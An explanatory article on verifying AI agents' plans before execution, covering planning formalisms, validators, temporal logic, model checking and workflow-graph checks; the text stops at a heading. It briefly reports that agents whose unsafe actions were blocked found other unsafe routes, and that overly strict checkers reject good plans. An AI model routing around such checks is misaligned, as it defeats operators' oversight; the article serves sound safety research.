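# Checking an AI agent's plan before it is carried out

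## What does it mean to check a plan before an agent runs it?

A pre-execution check tests a plan before its first action runs. The plan comes from an AI agent, a system in which a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) chooses actions and puts them in order. An action may be a call to a piece of software, a movement of a robot arm or a change to a company's database. For example, an airline's agent might plan to look up a reservation, cancel it and refund the customer. A checker tries to determine whether carrying out those steps would go wrong.

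### Plans, states and actions

The standard vocabulary comes from automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions. A state describes the world at one moment as a list of facts, each with a value, such as "lid: open". An action changes some of those values. Its precondition is what must be true before the action can run, and its effect is what the action makes true or false. Any fact the effect leaves out keeps its old value. The preconditions and effects of all the available actions together form an action model. A plan is a sequence of actions. The simplest kind is a fixed list, but a plan may also contain branches and loops.

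In *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides on planning, Nau (2025) writes γ(s, a) for the state that results from action a in state s, and leaves it undefined where a cannot run. A plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that starts in state s₀ produces the states s₁ = γ(s₀, a₁), s₂ = γ(s₁, a₂), and so on to sₙ. Checking a fixed plan mostly means answering questions about this sequence of states.

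For example, a laboratory robot might have to heat a sample in a small chamber with a lid. Four facts describe its world: whether the sample is inside the chamber, whether the lid is open, whether the heater is on, and whether the sample is hot. At the start, the sample is outside and cold, the lid is open, and the heater is off. The robot can take five actions.

| Action | Precondition | Effect |
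|---|---|---|
| load | lid open, sample outside | sample inside |
| close lid | lid open | lid closed |
| heater on | sample inside, heater off | heater on, sample hot |
| heater off | heater on | heater off |
| open lid | lid closed | lid open |

The goal is to end with a hot sample. The laboratory has a rule that the heater can be on only while the lid is closed. Suppose the agent proposes this plan: load, heater on, close lid, heater off, open lid.

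The table puts no condition about the lid on "heater on" because a precondition records what the equipment will physically do, and this heater will switch on with the lid open. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for software to run automated laboratories, points out that many centrifuges have interlocks that stop them from spinning with the lid open, whatever the controlling script commands. Other devices only raise an alarm and leave the decision to the controlling software, so a check missing from the software is a safety incident in its own right. The robot's heater is one of these less protected devices. If it had an interlock, "lid closed" would move into the precondition, and the faulty plan would fail to run.

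Describing actions in this way goes back to STRIPS, a planning program from the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) presented the program as a new way to apply theorem proving to problem solving. Researchers in program verification, the study of how to prove software correct, had already developed a similar pair of ideas. *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic* (Apt and Olderog, 2019) traces their work to a 1949 talk in which Alan Turing proposed that programmers attach "definite assertions" to a routine, which someone else could then check one at a time. Robert Floyd fully formalized the method for flowcharts in 1967. Two years later, Tony Hoare introduced the notation that people now write as {P} S {Q}, which means that if P is true before program S starts, Q will be true when S completes. A plan is a kind of small program, and current plan checkers borrow from both STRIPS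 and program verification.

### Can it run, does it work, is it safe?

A check can test whether every step of a plan can run, whether the plan reaches its goal, or whether it stays safe on the way. A plan can reach its goal only if every step can run, but it may run to the end and still miss the goal, or reach the goal after breaking a rule. Every step can run if each action's precondition holds in the state where the action is taken, so that every state in the chain exists. The plan reaches its goal if the last state, sₙ, satisfies the goal. It stays safe if no state from s₀ to sₙ breaks the rule.

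The robot's plan passes two of the three checks, because every step can run and the sample is hot at the end. But it breaks the rule, because the heater comes on while the lid is still open. Moving "close lid" ahead of "heater on" gives a plan that passes all three. A plan with no actions has the opposite problem, since it follows the rule but doesn't heat the sample.

The rule about the lid is a safety property, a precise statement that something bad never happens while the plan runs. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the idea a formal treatment that computer scientists still use. They treat a property as a set of permitted executions, where an execution is a sequence of states. The property counts as a safety property if every execution outside the set has some first stretch that no continuation can rescue. In symbols, with σ for an execution, σᵢ for its first i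 states, β for any continuation and P for the property:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Closing the lid a moment later does not change the fact that the heater was on while it was open. The violation is "irremediable" in the sense that it stays in the record of what happened, even if the open lid did no damage. Goals are liveness properties, Alpern and Schneider's name for properties that require a good thing to happen eventually. No partial execution can rule out a liveness property, because a cold sample can still become hot later. A checker can therefore identify the step at which a plan breaks a safety property, but it has to follow the plan to the end to find out whether it misses its goal, and there may be no single step at fault. The specification is the full set of properties that a plan must satisfy, including the goal if the checker tests for it.

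Current systems for language-model agents draw similar distinctions. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that checks an agent's plan before the agent calls any tool. It tests whether each call meets its precondition, whether the plan can get stuck partway, and whether every possible run obeys the organisation's policy. (Not getting stuck is weaker than reaching the goal, since a plan can end by refusing the request.) One of the paper's examples has the same flaw as the robot's plan. An airline agent looks up a reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked it, and cancels it if that was at most 24 hours ago. No step looks wrong by itself, but the policy also requires the agent to confirm that the passenger has not already flown any part of the trip, and the plan omits that step.

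### When the checker is wrong

A check is sound if it never passes a plan that breaks the property, and complete if it never rejects a plan that satisfies it. Meyer's example in *Soundness and Completeness* is a bank screening card payments. The bank misses a violation if it lets a fraudulent payment through, and raises a false alarm if it declines a traveller's legitimate purchase. It is trivial to achieve either soundness or completeness alone, since a checker that rejects every plan is sound and one that accepts every plan is complete.

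More realistic checkers fail in less obvious ways. Suppose the robot's checker examines only the final state. The heater is off by the end of the faulty plan, so the plan passes and the check is unsound. The check is still complete, because a plan that keeps the rule throughout also keeps it at the end. Suppose instead that the checker requires "close lid" directly before every "heater on", and "heater off" directly before every "open lid". No plan that breaks the rule can pass, so this check is sound. It is incomplete because it also rejects a harmless plan that heats the sample twice without opening the lid in between.

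A checker can easily be both sound and complete for the robot, because four two-valued facts allow only sixteen states and the plan has five steps. Meyer, who writes about the analysis of computer programs, notes that a theoretical limit known as Rice's theorem rules out having both for all sufficiently interesting problems. This limit becomes more relevant to plans as they gain loops and unknown inputs. If a checker can't be both, Meyer would give up completeness, because a missed error does more damage than a false alarm. This advice comes with a warning from experience that people abandon tools that hide real errors among false alarms. The warning presumably applies to agents too. A checker that rejects most good plans stops the agent from doing its job, and its operators will be tempted to switch the checker off.

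Soundness also holds only relative to the action model and the specification, because a checker has no access to anything else. The corrected plan, in which the robot closes the lid before it turns the heater on, passes every test above. But according to Yang and colleagues, makers of laboratory heat sealers warn that heater plates stay very hot for a considerable time after use, and a handover to another machine or a person can be dangerous even when the code is correct. The robot's model contains no fact for the heater's temperature, so a proof against that model cannot reveal that the last step exposes a hot surface. To catch this hazard, someone has to think of adding that fact and a rule that uses it.

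The formal model can also be wrong because a machine wrote it. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-5 to translate plans from English into a formal model. They then applied model checking, which automatically searches the model's possible behaviours for one that breaks a property. Some translations passed the check without fully reflecting the intent of the original plan, so the result was correct only for a slightly different plan.

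### Before, during and after the run

Checking can take place before, during or after execution. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) uses these three stages to sort research on agents. Of the 38 studies it reviews, 15 involve checking before execution, 8 during it and 6 afterwards. The other 9 are not tied to a particular stage.

Checking before execution covers the whole plan, including how its late steps depend on its early ones, and recovering from a rejection takes only the time to write a better plan. But the whole plan has to exist first. Dantas and colleagues observe that most of the 15 studies need a finite workflow that someone has laid out in advance, while most deployed agents choose each step based on what they have just found. An early check also relies on predicting what will happen when the plan is carried out. Nau lists ordinary ways for a robot's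 predictions to fail: the gripper slips on a doorknob, the door turns out to be locked, or somebody puts an extra object on the robot while it is working.

Checking during execution means testing each action just before it runs, or at most a few steps ahead. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes a laboratory agent with a gate that checks whether each command is well formed, fits the current progress of the experiment, and is physically feasible in the current state. For example, the gate stops the robot arm from picking up a pH meter while the arm still holds a test tube. Such a gate uses live information that no earlier check could have had. The laboratory software of Yang and colleagues therefore tests parameter ranges and the order of steps before the run, but waits until the run to check whether the heater is free and properly calibrated.

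A gate cannot examine actions that the agent has not yet chosen. This hardly matters for the heating robot, which can close the lid and continue after the gate blocks "heater on" at the second step. In the harder cases that concern He and colleagues, blocking an action prevents the violation but leaves the agent stuck, because its earlier actions have already ruled out every good way to continue. There is some evidence that blocking alone is not enough. In one study of agents handling customer transactions, reviewed by Dantas and colleagues, blocking up to 94% of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correctly finished in most settings, partly because the agents found other unsafe routes. This is a single study in a narrow domain, and Dantas and colleagues ask for a replication.

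Auditing after execution is based on better information than any earlier check, because there is a complete record of what happened. It can show who or what was at fault, expose a gap in the rules and improve the next plan, but it cannot prevent anything in the run it examines.

The value of an early check depends largely on whether the actions can be undone. Imagine that the robot has one dose of a reagent. It plans to add the reagent to the sample, heat the sample, and then immediately measure it with an instrument that accepts only cold samples. Every action passes its own check until the last, when a gate correctly blocks the hot sample from entering the instrument. By then the reagent is gone. A check of the whole plan would have found the conflict before the robot used the reagent. Yang and colleagues count consumed reagents and contaminated wells among the laboratory steps that nobody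 can reverse. Unauthorised payments and misconfigured deployments, which Dantas and colleagues mention, are equivalents in software. If every step can be reliably undone, a gate that blocks bad actions and rolls back the earlier ones gives most of the same benefit, though some work is wasted. If any step can't be, everything after it has to be checked before that step runs.

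## How is a fixed sequence of steps checked?

When the steps are fixed and the starting state is known, a checker can go through the plan's actions in order. For each action, it tests the precondition, applies the effect to get the next state, and tests the rule in that state. After the last action, it tests the goal. The method needs only a few lines of code. Given the action model, it is sound and complete because it visits exactly the states the plan will produce.

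### Working through the robot's plan

The table below applies this method to the laboratory robot's faulty plan. The rule is that the heater may be on only while the lid is closed.

| Step | Precondition holds? | Sample | Lid | Heater | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | outside, cold | open | off | yes |
| 1. load | yes | inside, cold | open | off | yes |
| 2. heater on | yes | inside, hot | open | on | **no** |
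| 3. close lid | yes | inside, hot | closed | on | yes |
| 4. heater off | yes | inside, hot | closed | off | yes |
| 5. open lid | yes | inside, hot | open | off | yes |

The plan fails at step 2. Swapping steps 2 and 3 repairs it.

| Step | Precondition holds? | Sample | Lid | Heater | Rule holds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | outside, cold | open | off | yes |
| 1. load | yes | inside, cold | open | off | yes |
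| 2. close lid | yes | inside, cold | closed | off | yes |
| 3. heater on | yes | inside, hot | closed | on | yes |
| 4. heater off | yes | inside, hot | closed | off | yes |
| 5. open lid | yes | inside, hot | open | off | yes |

The check in the second table required five tests of a precondition, six of the rule and one of the goal. A plan of n steps from a known state visits n + 1 states, so the number of tests grows only in proportion to the plan's length.

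A language model writes its plan as text, so a checker must first match that text to valid actions. The plan checker in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) requires every line to parse as an existing action before it tests the preconditions and the goal. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under rules about time, uses a more lenient verifier. If a model writes an action in the wrong format, the verifier replaces it with the valid action closest in spelling. This is reasonable for scoring a benchmark, but a pre-execution check that did the same might approve a different plan from the one the agent runs.

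### PDDL and the VAL validator

Planning researchers write action models in the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which dates from 1998. As Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) explain in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a PDDL description has two parts. The domain file defines the kinds of objects, the facts that can hold about them and the available actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL, the robot's action of turning on the heater looks like this:

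```
(:action turn-heater-on
  :precondition (and (sample-inside) (not (heater-on)))
  :effect (and (heater-on) (sample-hot)))
```

The standard program for checking PDDL plans is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox first built it for an international planning competition, where it had to check several thousand plans (*VAL*, 2004). They also wanted to use it to settle arguments about what PDDL means. Few people read a formal definition in detail, but anyone can run a plan through a validator and see whether it passes.

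In its simplest mode, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. With more detailed output, it identifies the failing actions and can also give repair advice. Howey and colleagues use the example of a factory machine whose start action has a long, complicated precondition that fails only because the machine is switched off. VAL picks out the false parts of the precondition. Its advice lists all the false conditions if they are joined with "and", or says to make at least one true if they are joined with "or". VAL does not choose the actions that would make the conditions true, since in the worst case that is as hard as planning from scratch.

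Language models can use this kind of feedback to write a corrected plan. Automatic checking also scales to long plans. Corrêa and colleagues ran VAL on every plan that several leading models produced for 360 new tasks, and discarded the plans that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the tasks, and the best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729, which a person could hardly check by hand.

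Weaker models need the check more. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) gave four models 50 tasks in ordinary English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. When a system had to write a complete plan first, the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks. When agents acted one step at a time, and any action with an unmet precondition ended the attempt, no configuration solved more than 40%. Most of the failed attempts ended with such an action.

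The second result is odd, because acting step by step is never harder than writing the whole plan first. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget of calls can always fetch the task description, write a whole plan and then carry it out. The agents they tested mostly didn't do this, and they rarely looked at the current state before changing it. The models included older, small ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the percentages probably understate what current agents can do. Asking for the whole plan first apparently didn't hurt these systems' performance, and it produces a plan that a validator can check.

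A validator that tests only preconditions and the goal would pass the robot's faulty plan, because the rule about the lid is not part of either. PDDL3, a later version of the language, can express rules about the whole run, and the tool's web page, *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'*, lists it as supported. Engineers can also build the rule into the actions, so that a step that would break it cannot run. *LexiCon* does this automatically. For the robot, it would be enough to add "lid closed" to the precondition of "heater on" and "heater off" to the precondition of "open lid", because only those two actions can bring about the forbidden combination. The altered model describes what the laboratory permits rather than what the equipment will physically do, so engineers should keep both versions.

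Simulation gets harder when quantities change continuously during an action. Howey and colleagues worked on operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose battery charges from solar panels while instruments drain it. The charge must never fall below a minimum, and checking it only at the start and end of each action can miss a violation. One of their examples is the condition t⁴ − 3t + 1 > 0 for times t between 0 and 3. The left-hand side is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but it is −1 at t = 1. To confirm that such a condition holds throughout, VAL has to find every point where the expression crosses zero. Howey and Long (2003), in *The Automatic Validation Tool for PDDL2.1*, refuse to trade accuracy for speed here. At that stage, VAL could guarantee an answer only for restricted kinds of change, such as linear effects.

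The validator may also have bugs. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (2022) uses Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to define what the part of PDDL that deals with time means and to prove that a working validator implements that definition. This guards against programming errors in the validator and ambiguities in PDDL, but not against an action model that misdescribes the equipment.

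### Rules about order and time

The rule about the lid concerns one state at a time, but many rules concern order. For example, a payment must come after an approval, or a valve that opens must close again. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact notation for such rules. It adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not" (¬). G means "in this state and every later one", F means "now or at some later point", and X means "in the next state". The formula p U q means that q eventually becomes true and p stays true until then.

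| Formula | Meaning | Faulty plan | Repaired plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| G(heater_on → lid_closed) | Whenever the heater is on, the lid is closed | false | true |
| F(sample_hot) | The sample gets hot at some point | true | true |
| ¬heater_on U lid_closed | The heater stays off until the lid closes, and the lid does close | false | true |
| G(heater_on → X ¬heater_on) | The heater never stays on for more than one step | false | true |

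The first and third formulas give the same results for these two plans but are not equivalent. A plan that closes the lid, opens it again and then turns on the heater satisfies the third formula, which restricts nothing after the first closing, but violates the first formula, which is the laboratory's actual rule.

The goal F(lid_closed) is true if the lid is closed at any point, so the repaired plan satisfies it even though the lid ends up open. If the lid must be closed at the end, the goal has to be written as F(G lid_closed), which means that from some point on the lid stays closed.

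LTL originally described runs that never end, such as those of an operating system. Plans do end, so Dantas and colleagues define a plan's safety in LTLf, the version for finite sequences. Many model checkers accept only endless runs. The usual workaround is to repeat the plan's last state forever, which can change the verdict on formulas that use X in the last state.

### Turning a plan into a question for a solver

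A model checker works on a Kripke structure, which describes everything a system can do. Ramani and colleagues define it as K = (S, S₀, R, L). S is a finite set of states, and S₀ contains the states in which a run can begin. R is the set of permitted transitions from one state to another, and L labels each state with the facts that are true in it.

For the repaired robot plan, S contains the six states s₀ to s₅ from the second table, and S₀ contains only s₀. R links each state to the next and s₅ to itself. The label of s₃ is {sample_inside, sample_hot, lid_closed, heater_on}. The structure is a single line with a loop at the end, because a fixed plan from a known start can produce only one sequence of states.

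Ramani and colleagues have a language model write this structure as input for NuSMV, an established model checker. Each fact becomes a true-or-false variable, and the initial conditions set its first value. Each action becomes an update to the variables that applies only if the action's precondition holds. An extra variable, "stage", counts through the plan so that the actions happen in order.

NuSMV can then use bounded model checking, which looks for a violation in runs up to a chosen length. The idea is to write "there is a run that breaks the property" as one large logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true. For runs of n steps the formula is:

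ψₙ = Init(s₀) ∧ Trans(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Trans(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ ¬Prop(s₀, …, sₙ)

Init requires the first state to be a permitted starting state. Each Trans requires a state to follow from the one before it. Prop is true if the run satisfies the property, so the "not" in front of Prop restricts the search to runs that break the property.

The robot's plan has six states with four facts each, so the solver has 24 variables. Init fixes the first four: the sample is outside and cold, the lid is open and the heater is off. In the faulty plan, the transition for step 2 is

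on₂ ∧ hot₂ ∧ (open₂ ↔ open₁) ∧ (inside₂ ↔ inside₁)

where on₂ means that the heater is on in state s₂, and so on. The heater comes on, the sample gets hot, and the lid and the sample stay where they were. For the rule about the lid, ¬Prop becomes

(on₀ ∧ open₀) ∨ (on₁ ∧ open₁) ∨ … ∨ (on₅ ∧ open₅)

The solver finds an assignment that makes the whole formula true, with both on₂ and open₂ true. Its 24 values, read in order, reproduce the run in the first table, which is the counterexample. No such assignment exists for the repaired plan.

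A fixed plan stops after n steps, so if a search of all n steps finds no counterexample, it proves that the plan follows the rule about the lid. If a program runs indefinitely, the same search can't rule out a counterexample longer than n steps.

The formula can pass an invalid plan if it handles preconditions badly. If Trans requires each precondition to hold, a plan with an impossible step has no complete run, so the formula has no solution, which is the same result as a pass. Writing preconditions as guards avoids this, but if a step with an unmet precondition changes nothing, a plan with an impossible but unnecessary step may still reach the goal and pass, whereas VAL would reject it. The safest encoding treats an unmet precondition as a violation in itself.

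This method becomes useful when some facts are unknown. In the robot example they are all known, so the method isn't needed and simulating the plan step by step gives the same answer. With k unknown yes-or-no facts at the start, there are up to 2ᵏ possible starting states, and simulation has to go through the plan once for each. Thirty unknown facts can give more than a billion states. Suppose nobody knows whether the robot's lid is open or whether its heater is on. The repaired plan then has four possible starting states, which are easy to check. It succeeds if the lid is open and the heater is off. If the lid is open and the heater is on, the rule is broken before the plan begins. If the lid is closed, the robot can't load the sample.

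Leaving the unknown facts out of Init lets a SAT solver check all the cases as a single question. The solver can often rule out huge groups of cases together instead of listing each one, but in the worst case the time still grows exponentially. Plans that branch on what the agent finds raise the same difficulty.

Several recent systems apply model checking to agents' plans. *As You Wish* (2026) uses the SPIN model checker to check missions that a language model writes for farm robots. A second language model independently writes the LTL rules. *CaMeLoT* (2026) converts an agent's plan from a restricted form of Python into a state machine and checks it before any tool runs. If the check fails, the planner can use the counterexample to try again.

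### Is it better just to ask the model?

These systems all depend on a translation into formal notation, but a language model that can translate a plan might also be able to judge it directly. Ramani and colleagues compared the two approaches on English plans from PlanBench, a set of planning problems for testing language models. They simplified the task to deciding whether each plan was valid. In the formal approach, the language model saw one worked example, then wrote a NuSMV model and an LTL goal for the checker. In the direct approach, it gave a verdict itself.

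| Model and approach | No usable result | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formal | 34.61% | 52.06% | 59.19% | 45.54% | 51.48% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 0% | 80.37% | 97.00% | 67.99% | 79.95% |
| GPT-5, formal | 6.87% | 95.89% | 99.44% | 93.34% | 96.30% |
| GPT-5, direct | 0% | 99.59% | 99.65% | 99.65% | 99.65% |

Precision is the share of approved plans that are valid, so low precision means bad plans are getting through. Recall is the share of valid plans that are approved, so low recall means many valid plans are being rejected. F1 combines the two. The scores leave out cases that produced no usable result, which happened mostly because the model wrote something NuSMV could not parse. If those cases count as failures, GPT-5 gave the right verdict on about 89% of plans with the formal approach, compared with more than 99% when it judged the plans directly.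 The formal approach also took about three times as long.

With GPT-5, the formal approach rejected about one valid plan in 15, while direct judgement rejected about one in 290. The formal approach's approvals were also wrong slightly more often, at about one in 180 against one in 290. NuSMV follows its input exactly, so the extra errors almost certainly come from the translation. One possible source is that Ramani and colleagues write the goal as F(goal), a formula that is satisfied even by a plan that reaches its goal and then undoes it.

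On these numbers, there is little reason to have a language model translate each plan if only the verdict matters. The formal approach does also provide a counterexample that shows where the plan fails, and a written model that people can inspect and correct. It is most useful when people write and test the action model once and then use it for thousands of plans. PlanBench's problems come from formal planning domains, so a validator with the original action model would have judged every plan correctly without a language model.

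The near-perfect score for direct judgement was also measured on small problems. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the block-stacking tasks in PlanBench involve at most five blocks, and their shortest solutions have at most 16 steps. Accuracy on plans of that size may not carry over to plans of several hundred steps.

*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses mathematics and small trained models to study whether transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can check plans. The team trained some transformers on plans of 11 to 100 actions and tested them on plans of up to 200. The results depended on the type of action. If every action actually changes the facts it mentions, a network can keep track of those facts by counting. For example, if "close lid" can run only when the lid is open, comparing the number of closings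 with the number of openings gives the lid's position. The trained networks remained accurate on longer plans of this type.

If a redundant "close lid" is allowed but has no effect, the count becomes misleading, and the network has to find the last command that changed something. Sarrof and colleagues proved that, in their framework, networks should not be expected to generalize to plans longer than those they trained on in some domains like this. In their tests, accuracy fell as plans grew. The networks did no better than guessing where an action's effect depended on the current state, as in a puzzle where pressing a light also toggles its neighbours.

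These networks used the old GPT-2 design and had to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning. A current model can apply the step-by-step method in prose by writing down the state after each step. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, told models to check their own plans this way and revise any they found faulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on block-stacking problems rose from 49.8% to 89.3%, with VAL judging the final plans. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones should do better.

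Ramani and colleagues ran GPT-5 on its "low" reasoning setting, and no one seems to have repeated their comparison with a 2026 model, so both of GPT-5's scores probably understate what is possible now. Better models would presumably make fewer errors in both translation and direct judgement, so it is hard to predict which approach would gain more.

### VeriPlan and rules written by users

Some plans have no ready-made action model because the rules are in the user's head. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for such cases. One of its test problems is a version of the river-crossing puzzle in which a counsellor must escort three relatives to another room one at a time, without leaving either of two hostile pairs alone together.

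VeriPlan's rule translator uses GPT-4 to pick out the rules in the user's request. It sorts them into types, such as fixed times, sequences and things that must not happen together, and fills in an LTL template for each. It then translates the filled-in templates back into English, and the user ticks the rules that are right. GPT-4 also drafts a plan and translates it into the language of PRISM, another model checker. PRISM tests the plan against the confirmed rules, and any violations go back to GPT-4, which can make up to three attempts in total.

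Users confirm an English paraphrase and never have to read the formula, so they can miss a difference between the two. One entry in VeriPlan's table of templates translates "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" as G(Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty. Even on a generous reading, the formula requires only that a party take place at or after that time, so a plan that holds it on Friday would pass.

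Users can also set a slider for how strictly each rule applies. VeriPlan always enforces a rule set to 100%. It samples from the other rules, picking the less strict ones less often, so a rule at 50% may not be checked in a given round. One participant set the rule against relatives travelling unescorted to 70% to negotiate with the system. Four of the 12 participants found it unclear what the percentages did.

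Each participant in the VeriPlan study worked on two of three problems, using the full system and three reduced versions. They rated the full system's performance significantly higher than that of GPT-4 alone (p = 0.0013). They also rated it much higher than a version that kept the model checker but lacked the rule translator (p = 0.0011). Five people gave up on that version after at most two attempts because it had misinterpreted their rules and they couldn't correct it. Ease-of-use ratings did not differ significantly. These ratings are users' opinions, and the study did not measure whether VeriPlan's plans broke fewer rules, so it is better evidence that people want to see and correct the rules than that the checking works.

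The same group's newer system, described in *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), replaces both the templates and the sliders. Users write rules freely and mark each one as hard or soft. A model checker tests the plan against the hard rules, and a language model rates it against the soft ones. GPT-4 still translates the plan for the model checker. In one test it turned "Dice tomatoes and basil" into a mixing step, so a hard rule about chopping would not have applied to that step.

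## Can plans with branches, loops and unknown inputs be checked?

An agent's plan is rarely a fixed sequence of steps, because agents call tools whose results aren't known in advance. *CaMeLoT* gives the example of an analyst who asks an assistant to handle an alert in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. If the alert concerns an important machine, the assistant should confirm the alert and then disconnect the machine from the network. The assistant has to look up how important the machine is, so the plan needs a branch for each case. Other requests need loops. To refund every customer whose parcel was lost, an agent has to work through a list of unknown length.

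Plans that several agents share have the same problem. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) describes plans as graphs in which one agent's output becomes the next agent's input. An agent that extracts the sections of a document might return plain text when the next agent expects structured data. The paper's system tests each output after the subtask has run. A check made before execution doesn't have the outputs, so it has to cover every answer the tools might give.

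### Counting paths and states

Unknown tool results multiply the number of paths to check, just as unknown starting facts do. A plan of 30 steps with two possible outcomes each has 2³⁰ paths, or about 1.07 billion. A checker that simulated a million paths a second would need about 18 minutes to cover them all, and more than 36,000 years for a plan of 60 steps.

Most of this work is repetition. If an agent looks up 30 invoices, each either paid or unpaid, the number of distinct states depends on what the agent has to remember while carrying out the plan.

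| What the plan remembers | Distinct states |
|---|---|
| Whether any invoice so far is unpaid | 61 |
| How many invoices so far are unpaid | 496 |
| Exactly which invoices are unpaid | 2,147,483,647 |

In the first row, all 1.07 billion paths run through the same 61 states, so a checker that merges identical states finishes almost at once. In the last row, merging doesn't help because every path leads to a different state. This exponential growth in the number of states is called state explosion. It gets worse when several agents run at the same time, because the numbers of states are multiplied together. Five agents with 12 states each have up to 12⁵ = 248,832 joint states.

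The usual remedy is abstraction, which means leaving out details that the rule doesn't depend on. If the rule is that the agent may send its report only to the finance department, the checker can ignore whether each invoice is paid. But an abstraction can leave out too much. Suppose the plan sends a reminder only if it finds an unpaid invoice, and the rule forbids reminders to customers who owe nothing. A model that ignores payment allows a reminder in every case, so the checker raises a false alarm about reminders the plan would never send. To keep the check sound, an abstraction may add impossible runs but must not remove possible ones, because the plan might break the rule in a run that was removed.

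### Why no checker works for every program

Merging states is guaranteed to finish only if the number of states is finite. A plan with unrestricted loops and unlimited memory is an ordinary computer program, and no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do something forbidden.

No checker can always finish and always answer correctly when asked whether a program will delete the database. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs it on the program's own text and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The program would delete the database if the checker answered that it never does, and stop without deleting anything if the checker answered that it does, so the checker would be wrong either way. Alan Turing used an argument of this kind in 1936 to show that no algorithm can decide whether every program eventually stops. Rice's theorem, the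 limit that Meyer describes, extends the result to all non-trivial properties of what programs do.

A checker can still work for many programs. Its designers can restrict the language in which agents write plans, so that every plan has a finite model. They can accept some false alarms. Or they can ask for a hint that helps the checker analyze a loop, and reject the plan if the hint isn't good enough.

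Some questions stay undecidable even when every agent has a finite model. One that Dantas and colleagues mention is what a group of agents can jointly bring about. This is undecidable if the agents remember everything they have seen but can't see each other's internal state, which is the realistic case for language-model agents.

### Checking a workflow graph

Many developers define the outline of an agent's behaviour in advance as a graph. Each node is a step, such as a tool call or a human review, and each edge is a permitted move to another step. The language model chooses among the edges during the run. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts such graphs from four agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK), so nobody has to write a formal model by hand.

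Agentproof first checks the structure of the graph. It looks for steps with no way out and prints the path that leads to them. In one example, a developer adds a drafting step for normal-priority emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step. The agent then silently stops whenever such an email arrives, and a test reveals this only if it includes one. Agentproof can also check whether a person always reviews a sensitive action, by deleting every human step from the graph and looking for a remaining route from the start to the sensitive tool. This stronger check is optional, and the basic version only checks whether the graph contains a human step anywhere.

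For rules about order, Agentproof turns the rule into an automaton, a small machine that reads the steps one at a time and keeps track of whether the rule still holds. Take the rule that after the agent drafts an email, a person must review it before the agent drafts another. The automaton has three states: idle, waiting for a review, and violated. Suppose the agent's graph lets it skip the review for short emails and then return for the next email. Agentproof explores pairs made up of a step in the graph and a state of the automaton:

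| Step in the graph | State of the automaton |
|---|---|
| classify email | idle |
| draft | waiting |
| send | waiting |
| classify next email | waiting |
| draft | **violated** |

The search must end even if the agent could go round this loop forever, because six steps and three automaton states give at most 18 pairs, and the search visits each pair only once.

The example also exposes a weakness. If the inbox holds a single email, the agent sends an unreviewed email without breaking the rule, because the published definition does not count a run that ends with the automaton still waiting as a violation. Agentproof did report a missing review after a drafted email in one test, so the software may be stricter than the definition. Another rule in the paper, "tool:deploy -> F tool:approve", requires approval after a deployment, when most organisations would want it before.

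Xavier and colleagues wrote 18 test workflows of 5 to 12 steps, modelled on the frameworks' official examples and on known mistakes. Five had structural defects: two had dead ends, one had an exit that no path could reach, one had wrongly labelled branches, and one had a tool step with no tool. Ten had no human review, although some of these did low-risk work that arguably needs none. Agentproof can find these defects, but the team included them on purpose, so the counts don't measure how common they are in practice. The team also checked 15 rules about order. The largest search visited 24 pairs, and the method found a missing review that ten random simulated runs of the same workflow had not revealed.

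The structural checks are fast, taking 0.04 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 50 steps and about 105 milliseconds on one of 5,000. They are limited more by what the graph leaves out. It doesn't record the conditions under which the agent takes each branch, so the search includes paths that can never happen, and nobody has measured how many false alarms this causes. In LangGraph workflows, Agentproof identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would wrongly classify a step called "manager sign-off" as a language-model step. The graph also contains no data, so it can show that a review comes before an email but not who receives the email.

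*AgentFlow* (2026) adds some of this missing information by tracing how data moves between an agent's prompts, memory and tools. It reports 238 cases, across 5,399 real agent programs, in which the contents of a prompt could reach a tool in a risky way. This is better evidence that such flaws occur in real code than Agentproof's 18 examples.

### Proving that a loop is safe

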